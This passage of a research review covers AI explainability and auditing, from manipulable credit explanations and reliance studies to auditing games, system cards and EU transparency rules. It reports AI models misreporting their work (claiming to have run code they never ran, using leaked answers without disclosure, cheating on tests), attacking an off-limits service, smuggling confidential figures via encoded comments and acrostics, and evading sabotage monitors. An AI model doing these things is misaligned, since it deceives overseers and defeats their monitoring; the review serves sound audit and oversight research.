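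They then argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can check the bank's explanation against a correct one. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, so it could pick whichever defensible explanation suited it. In their experiments on the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. In an artificial example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to both moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

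Having an outside examiner check the explanations would not solve the problem either. The examiner would need to run the model on chosen inputs to learn whether the explanations match it. With that access, the examiner could test directly for discrimination, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that the bank's explanations are then redundant.

This last step supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. An examiner with access to the model could also run LIME or KernelSHAP independently, and Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods. They care that the examiner designs the tests, so they object to explanations that the bank supplies. The methods may still be useful to an examiner. Most applicants have no access to the model, and even a self-serving list of reasons may show them that the bank relied on a wrong record.

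Sarpong and Commey trace both manipulation and disagreement between methods to assumptions that users rarely see, and they want studies to report those assumptions. A regulator could go further and prescribe the method, settings and reference data instead of leaving those choices to the bank. But the bank would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could object to a design that predicts well.

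Another reply is to demand testable claims. If a bank says that an extra €10,000 of income would have led to approval, one run of the model can confirm or refute it. Such tests would catch false claims, but they wouldn't stop a bank from choosing the most convenient of 100 true ones. Requiring the closest counterfactual under a fixed distance measure would leave the bank far less choice. It would also be more informative, because *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* shows that a counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest reveals the decision for every input that is closer to the original. Common search methods don't provide this guarantee.

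Checking explanations without access to the model is much harder. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers regulators or groups of users who have only the predictions and explanations for a set of examples. One difficulty is that a local explanation describes the model's behavior on inputs very close to one person's, and the set may contain nobody that similar.

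Explanations can also be uninformative when the provider acts in good faith. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that exact SHAP values support no reliable conclusions about a decision tree's other predictions if the tree could be arbitrarily deep, even when the user has explanations for many cases. They become informative once the user knows a limit on the depth. An honest bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing how complex its model is. This paper and the two critical papers share an author, Ulrike von Luxburg, so they are not fully independent, though anyone can check the proofs.

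*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues the opposite for medicine. The two positions are partly compatible because Bordt and colleagues regard medical diagnosis as cooperative to a degree. A hospital and the company that supplies its diagnostic software both want correct diagnoses, but their interests could diverge after a patient is harmed.

Recent work on contesting decisions mostly extends the criticism. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds counterfactuals and LIME of limited value to people who want to challenge a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that information about a model's uncertainty can help these people, though it is not really an explanation. For instance, a rejected applicant could argue that the model gave approval and refusal nearly equal probability.

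*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people need access to evidence, somewhere to bring a complaint, clear standards and effective remedies, as well as explanations. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that she has "insufficient credit history". Even if that is exactly what the model relied on, she can't check whether the assessment is accurate or find out how the lender treated similar applicants.

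## Auditability: whether an explanation helps someone find a problem

Auditability is how well the available evidence lets an outside investigator reach correct conclusions about a system. It differs from faithfulness and from disclosure, which is what a developer makes available. Suppose a lender gives a regulator an exact copy of its model's weights. The disclosure is complete and the copy is perfectly faithful, but a regulator who can't run the model, or doesn't know what to look for in billions of numbers, still can't tell whether the model discriminates.

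The same evidence can be enough for one investigator and useless to another. Besides the evidence itself, the outcome depends on:

- access, such as whether the investigator can run the model or sees only its past decisions
- the tools available for searching the evidence
- time and money
- the investigator's skill
- the problem they are looking for, since a penalty for one postcode is easier to miss than a refusal of everyone under 25

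Uplift is how much a tool changes an investigator's success rate. If auditors find a flaw in 40 of 100 attempts without heat maps and in 55 of 100 with them, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift is negative when the tool lowers the success rate.

### What people learn from explanations

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict what a model will do. In a forward test, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In a counterfactual test, like the one for written reasoning, the reader predicts the output for an altered input. Both tests need a control group that does the same task without the explanation.

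Comprehension is harder to measure because people can feel that they understand a system when they don't. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany that worked on reusable study designs. The report separates perceived understanding, which participants rate themselves, from actual understanding, which researchers test with questions about the system. It recommends measuring both to see whether an explanation has made people overconfident. It also recommends analysing questions individually, because a total score can hide differences in their difficulty.

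One scheme in the report distinguishes knowing what a system did, knowing why, and being able to predict what it would do next or what would change the outcome. An applicant who can repeat the stated reason for a refusal may still not know what would have led to approval. Timo Speith, one of the seminar's speakers, had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications. He suggested that researchers say whether they are measuring how well people understand the explanation, the output or the model.

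Stumpf and colleagues advise checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on people. Otherwise a study might show only that participants had learned a false account of the model well. In a talk, Nava Tintarev pointed out that researchers rarely replicate studies of explanations. Her own replications drew attention to the choice of baseline, the difficulty of the task, and whether each participant sees every type of explanation or only one.

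Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured this by how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their first choice. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. People could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected about half of the good advice.

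Decision accuracy alone doesn't measure appropriate reliance. In a task with two possible answers, the change in a person's accuracy is

ΔA = p·R − (1 − p)·W,

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, R is the rise in how often the person follows right advice, and W is the rise in how often they follow wrong advice. If the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises both rates by 5 points, accuracy rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. The person now does slightly better but is no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

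### How rarely researchers test people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned human testing, and 128 of the 253, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested an explanation method on people.

The true share is probably higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "evaluation", "test" or "feedback", but not before "study", so it could miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested users. The two surveys cover different sets of papers, but both found that most papers did not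 test users.

Studies that test explanations with people are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (2025), Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues reviewed 42 studies in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. They found few tests of statistical significance and many studies with no comparison group. They also distinguish real tasks, in which a doctor decides a patient's case with the system's help, from proxy tasks, in which the doctor only rates the system. A high rating doesn't show that the doctor would catch a wrong diagnosis.

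Researchers who apply existing explanation methods often don't evaluate them, with or without human participants. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) found that 81% of 187 application papers published from 2016 to 2022 called a model explainable without evaluating the explanation method.

### Convincing explanations and better decisions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 320 people. Each participant made 20 decisions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, and three groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

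Marusich and colleagues found that the explanations they tested made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44) but did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). There was evidence that people followed it more both when its prediction was right and when it was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations also seemed to make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

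The result suggests that the explanations did not greatly improve decisions, but it does not prove that they had no effect on accuracy. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so a general rise of 5 percentage points in reliance would have raised accuracy by only about 2 points. With 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a change of that size.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants the AI's answer before its explanation, which separates the effects of the two. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate. Comparing only the first and last stages would have made the gain from the answer look like an effect of the explanation.

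Explanations can help people accept good advice without helping them correct wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against reading these results as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The rate of correcting wrong advice matters more for an auditor, whose job is to find errors.

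Changing the type of explanation may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in overreliance between types of explanation when people used an AI system to help check factual claims.

### Auditing games

The people in these studies judged single decisions. An auditor often has the harder task of finding a fault in a system without knowing what it is. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Three of four human teams succeeded in an early game, but a team can't play again once it knows the answer. More recent games use AI investigators, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like.

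*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The models usually do not disclose the behaviour when asked. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that describe it. One model in each pair is more resistant to disclosing it.

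The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Each audit had four steps:

1. The investigator receives ordinary chat access to the model and, in most set-ups, one additional tool.
2. It questions the model and uses the tool until it has written 25,000 tokens.
3. It names up to ten behaviours that the model might have.
4. Another language model checks whether any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. One match counts as success.

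Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 tool set-ups, running 16 audits of each model in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 audits. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while internal tools read or change its activations.

| Set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, in which the model continues a text outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and text completion, with a second AI model to write many varied prompts | 58.0% |
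| Chat and summaries from Petri, a program that had already tested the model in many conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering, which changes activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The range in the second row covers text completion and two similar tools that the investigator had to operate by itself. None of the three tools helped until a second AI model wrote the prompts.

Text completion with the second model's help had the best average success rate, 58.0%, but its results varied widely between types of model. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two types that had learned from documents. The four types have equal weight in the average, so the rate for models that had learned from conversations must average only about 31%. A model that has learned from documents about itself may readily write another, so text completion suits the way the first two types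 were trained.

The effect of internal tools also depended on the type of model. This table averages the results of five of them.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Resistance to admitting it | Uplift from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lower | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Lower | About 0 |
| Documents | Higher | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Higher | −3.8 points |

Taken alone, the results for the models in the first row suggest that internal tools help auditors, but on the models in the last row, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

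How well a tool worked also depended on the problem. Investigators with Petri's summaries found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone.

### Why evidence may not help an investigator

Extra information can't harm an ideal investigator, who could always ignore it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove this along with an upper limit on uplift when the task is to predict a model's yes-or-no decisions:

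0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

Here A is the best achievable accuracy, D is the set of questions and answers already seen, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. The term I measures how much W reveals about the model's decision Y on a new input X, beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If a tool only repeats what the investigator can read in the conversation, both I and the uplift are 0.

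The negative results in AuditBench must therefore come from how the investigator used its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the evidence the tools produced with what investigators did next, and found three main problems.

Investigators often failed to use a good tool. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a second model, they never tried it. When they could choose the opening words of a model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

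Other tools distracted investigators. Those who read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those who had only chat, and many pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering often misled investigators by making models confess to faults they did not have.

Investigators also failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

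This gap may depend on the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is no longer among the strongest models. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better investigators may need less help with their tools. The audits therefore measure what one investigator could do with each tool, which may be less than the tool's output allows.

### When the model explains itself

A tool that reads a model's internals can seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. If investigators who read activations find a hidden rule and investigators who ask three vague questions do not, better questions might have revealed it just as well. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder.

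To control for it, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a planted rule. Each input had ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and the rule used between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their real rule, others learned to give a false explanation that named the wrong fields, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without additional evidence, then predicted other decisions by the same model. The table shows the investigator's accuracy in per cent.

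| Evidence | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's own explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching, which scores fields using gradients | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and features from a sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

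The column headings describe the explanations the models had learned to give, which only investigators in the second row saw. These investigators were the most accurate in the table when the explanations were true, but less accurate than those who saw only the decisions when the explanations were false. Relevance patching gave similar accuracy in all three columns. An auditor rarely knows in advance whether a model's explanations are true, so a tool that doesn't depend on them is valuable even if it improves accuracy by only a few points.

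Zhong and colleagues also examined why most internal tools failed. Scores from gradient methods depended mainly on whether a field was part of the rule. The output of the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, mostly reflected which field was being examined. It could show that the model's activations encoded a car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision.

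### How planting a behaviour affects the audit

The differences between types of model in AuditBench raise the question of whether auditing games measure the tools or how researchers made the models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and two base models, and adjusted the training so that versions of the same behaviour appeared about equally often.

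Internal tools detected a behaviour much more easily with some training methods than with others. No method was consistently the easiest or hardest to audit, but models that acquired the behaviour during their normal later training were often among the hardest. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation, although the researchers checked this for only one behaviour.

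The largest drop came when a different base model learned the behaviour by training on the first model's outputs. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on the original models but 16.3% on the new ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training texts had an unnatural style that left a trace in the activations, and that the new models did not inherit this trace. They recommend testing tools on models made in several ways and always reporting how often the planted behaviour appears.

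Training had also made the models from *Pando* worse at ordinary conversation, so Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of them in *How to train your model organism*. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but damage to the original models may explain part of the logit lens's poor result.

Wang and colleagues then planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models and audited 163 of them. All three internal tools helped investigators find the race bias, but honesty steering made them worse at finding the age bias. Investigators without internal tools did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (ρ = 0.79). Being more like the base model did not always make a bias easier to find. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about it,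 whereas among models with the gender bias, those with better conversation skills revealed less.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that models had acquired in normal training. Its method, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

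In one example, a user asks Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contains the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma says that it returns 2 to 9. CHIVE proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the original prompt 30 times. Gemma gets the range wrong in 26 responses.
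2. An AI investigator proposes a cause, here that the names "max" and "min" mislead Gemma.
3. The investigator renames them "a" and "b", leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the new prompt 30 times. Gemma now makes the error once.
4. It tests other possible causes in the same way, and a separate AI judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

The error rate fell by 83 points, which is strong evidence that the names mattered. Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour by at least 30 points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the behaviour by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15, and they excluded the rest to avoid borderline cases.

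A second AI model, the predictor, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an internal tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

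| Evidence | GPT-5.5 as predictor | Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's performance, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model under investigation and with other limits on how often the predictor could use a tool.

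The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar error from an earlier run of the experiment. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had correctly traced the name to the default setting.

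### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues report that all three tools had helped investigators in earlier audits of planted behaviours. Sparse autoencoders, however, gave little benefit on average in AuditBench.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to detect because they introduce something out of place. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, its activations may contain that word when nothing in the conversation relates to it, which an investigator can look for. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually already in the prompt. A tool might report that Gemma is representing parameter names and a numerical range, but the auditor needs to know whether one caused the error in the other. Only three of the natural-language autoencoder's 479 true claims included the causal link.

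The investigators also had different tasks. In AuditBench they had to discover an unknown behaviour, while in CHIVE the predictor already knew the behaviour and a possible cause, and had to judge whether that cause was real. A tool could be good at suggesting where to look but poor at checking a suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues respond that strong language models rarely need help with suggestions. When they described four behaviours that researchers had previously explained with an internal tool, two Claude models usually guessed the published cause within three attempts. But these models were told what the odd behaviour was, while the investigators in AuditBench had to find the behaviour themselves and often failed.

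CHIVE may also favour predictors that only read the conversation. It selects behaviours with a clear cause that can be changed by editing the prompt, and a careful reader can often spot such causes. Tools that read a model's internals may be more useful when no such edit exists, for example when an auditor suspects a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit but regard failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for the harder ones.

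The study also limited tools to reading activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The finding therefore doesn't cover steering, ablation or circuit methods. Nobody knows how high a score is possible without running the edits.

The two studies differ in the model, the task, the baseline and the investigator, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A clearer test would give one investigator the same tools and the same kind of question for both planted and natural behaviours. For now, uplift on planted behaviours is weak evidence that a tool will explain natural ones. For an auditor who can run the model, CHIVE is a simpler option because it measures the effect of an edit directly, and a full investigation costs about two dollars.

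### What an audit test has to fix

An uplift figure is meaningful only for a particular baseline, budget, type of access, set of models and success rule. Two studies that differ in any of these can report different uplifts for the same tool.

Studies should compare a tool with a baseline in which the same investigator makes good use of methods that need fewer resources. In one type of model from AuditBench, investigators found an opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, in 8 when they added a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 when they used text completion with a second model's help. Comparing the autoencoder only with chat would therefore overstate its value. Studies should also name the investigator, because a stronger one may find more without the tool or make better use of it.

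Investigators need the same budget with and without the tool, and it has to be large enough to be realistic. *Pando* found that, for models that gave false explanations or none, relevance patching improved investigators' predictions by about 10 points when they saw only three decisions, but by 4 to 5 points when they saw ten. Reporting uplift at several budgets would show whether a tool helps investigators find something new or only saves them time.

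An auditor's access can include earlier versions of a model as well as its activations. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing a model with its version from before the behaviour was planted. An outside auditor of a commercial system may not have such a version, so evaluations should score tools that need one separately from tools that do not.

The models should vary in how they acquired the behaviour, how strongly they show it and how readily they disclose it, and researchers should report results for each type of model as well as the average. The set should also include natural behaviours, to the extent that researchers can establish their causes by experiment.

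The measured uplift depends on how success is defined. In *Pando*, when the models gave no explanations, relevance patching improved predictions by 4.7 points but improved a score for naming the right fields by 16.8. Investigators had often identified which fields the model used without working out the exact thresholds. A regulator looking for a forbidden factor would care more about the score for naming fields.

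A rule should also count false alarms. AuditBench allows ten guesses, and every model in it has a planted behaviour, so its success rates do not measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a sound model. Suppose a method detects 58% of faulty models but also reports a fault in half of the sound ones. If 10 of 100 models are faulty, it will raise about 6 correct alarms and 45 false ones, and a regulator who acted on every alarm would be wrong almost nine times out of ten.

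## What developers disclose and what rules require

Most people who want to judge an AI system cannot audit it, so they rely on what the developer publishes, ratings of those publications, and the few outsiders the developer lets in. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers need different information because they make different decisions, so one document is unlikely to serve them all.

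### Model cards and system cards

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model. System cards also cover what surrounds the model, such as filters, tools and monitoring. For example, when a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, a different model may take over the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that these handovers made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, an effect that tests of the model alone would have missed.

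That card appeared on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. The two cards contain different kinds of evidence about why a model behaves as it does.

| | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Written reasoning | Internal activations |
| Question | Can a monitor tell from the reasoning what the model did? | Do the activations reveal something the model did not write? |
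| Method | The monitorability tests of Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor | A Claude-based investigator reads a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations |
| Cases | Tasks with known answers, some with planted hints | Conversations that monitoring had already flagged |
| Result | g-mean² scores at different lengths of reasoning | Ten patterns of behaviour and two detailed examples |

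#### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI gave the monitor either Astra's reasoning, its actions, or the full record. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning revealed less on average than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter and sometimes empty reasoning, but in two tests the gap remained when the reasoning was long. In one, on health questions, the planted influence changed Astra's answers but the reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of it, which is the same failure the hint test is designed to detect.

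Astra was also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at shaping its reasoning on request. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra's ability grew during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that this ability fell with more post-training.

Some scores are easy to misread without the card's commentary. In one test, Astra's higher score could be mistaken for better behaviour. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but the monitor caught Astra more often from its actions because Astra hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

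Outsiders can repeat part of this work because most of the test data and the code for the metric are public, but they would also need the model's raw reasoning, which even invited testers may not have. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, compared some results with the older GPT-5.5 because it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

The loss of monitorability also affects another result in the card. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. Readers would need the monitor's detection rate for each model to rule this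 out.

Tests of the models' actions support the claim that Astra behaves better. When OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and left an off-limits service within reach, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the service in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort and Astra never did. The improvement is probably real, but its size in ordinary coding work is uncertain.

#### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic wanted evidence of Mythos 5.1's intentions that did not depend on the model's written reasoning. In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no tool for running code. At those words, an autoencoder's output included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

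The conversation alone shows that the model's claim was false. The evidence that the model internally represented the claim as false comes from the autoencoder, and the card gives no score for how faithful the autoencoder's descriptions are. The activations may have encoded only that the conversation had no tools, and the autoencoder could have produced the same phrase from that. Karvonen and colleagues found that such descriptions did not help AI predictors identify the causes of another model's behaviour, and sometimes misled them.

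The analysis also gives no rates for the ten patterns. The conversations were not a random sample, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so the analysis can show that a pattern occurred but not how common it is in the released version.

Another test in the card is easier to interpret. Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the solution was already somewhere in the files, and checked whether the final message to the user disclosed where the answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. Hint tests are similar, but they check the reasoning instead of the final message.

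#### Comparing the two cards

OpenAI and Anthropic both used SHADE-Arena, which gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. They ran and scored it differently, so the results in their cards don't show which company's model is harder to monitor. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and reports g-mean². Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor, searched for the prompts that made each model stealthiest, and reports how often the model completed the side task without raising enough suspicion to be flagged. Mythos 5.1 did so 16–17% of the time when the monitor could see its reasoning.

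Cards also change after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected some of Astra's health scores because of a misconfigured test, renamed one measure of behaviour and removed a plot. Anyone who cites a card should give the date of the version they used. A newer model may also have replaced the one a card describes, as happened when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

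### Turning disclosure into a score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on how much they publish about their main models. It has 100 indicators, each covering a particular piece of information, such as how much computing power a company used for training. A company gets one point for each piece it discloses.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition found for this report, scored 13 companies. The average score was 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

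| Edition | Companies | Average score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers collected public information themselves |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports, which could include newly disclosed information |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | New indicators, and stricter requirements for several others |

The averages don't show that companies became more open in 2024 and then more secretive. In 2024, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of that year's rise may therefore have come from asking them for it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators. The new ones cover matters such as data acquisition, usage data and monitoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that the team set stricter standards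 for several indicators to ensure that disclosures were useful.

A company can therefore lose points without disclosing any less. Suppose it satisfied 60 indicators in one edition, and the next edition replaces 30 indicators, including 20 of those 60. If the company still satisfies the remaining 40 and satisfies 5 of the replacements, its score falls to 45.

The average also depends on which companies are included. Without xAI and Midjourney, which the index first scored in 2025, that year's average would have been about 45. Measuring a real change in openness would require scoring the same companies on the same indicators under the same rules.

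A more basic objection is that the index counts disclosures without verifying their accuracy. A developer that publishes a careless estimate of its energy use can earn the same point as one that publishes a metered figure. Likewise, a published explanation of how a model works may be unfaithful to the model.

Disclosure is useful because journalists, researchers and regulators can check and dispute a claim only after a company has published it. A company that publishes a false figure also risks its reputation. This works well for claims that outsiders can test, such as a model's score on a public benchmark, but less well for claims about training data and computing power, because the evidence usually stays inside the company. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of how much companies disclose, but a high score is not evidence that their explanations are faithful.

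### What the rules ask for

Three duties in the EU's AI Act and three voluntary technical standards deal with transparency or explanation, but none of the six prescribes a test of whether an explanation is faithful. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed some of the duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

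| Rule or standard | What it covers | Closest it comes to a test of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that providers of high-risk systems give to deployers, the organisations that use them | Requires accuracy metrics for the system, but not for its explanations |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanations for people affected by certain decisions | Requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" |
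| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of general-purpose models | Requires the results of the model's evaluation |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | A taxonomy of information about AI systems | Gives organisations common categories for what they disclose |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Aims and methods of explainability | Describes approaches that suit different needs |
| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency for autonomous systems | Defines levels that an assessor can check |

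#### Information for deployers

A system that assesses people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk under the Act. Article 13 requires its provider to make it transparent enough for a lender to interpret its output and use that output properly. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider could meet this requirement with SHAP values, but the article doesn't specify which reference input to use or how to check the result.

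These duties do not apply yet. According to the trade federation Leaseurope (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

#### Explanations of individual decisions

Under Article 86, the loan applicant can ask the lender for an explanation if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

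The term "main elements" doesn't settle how to rank the factors in a decision, and neither does "principal reasons," the term for what American lenders must give refused applicants. An explanation can also be clear and meaningful to the applicant without being faithful to the model.

It is less clear when people can use this right. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

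#### Documentation of general-purpose models

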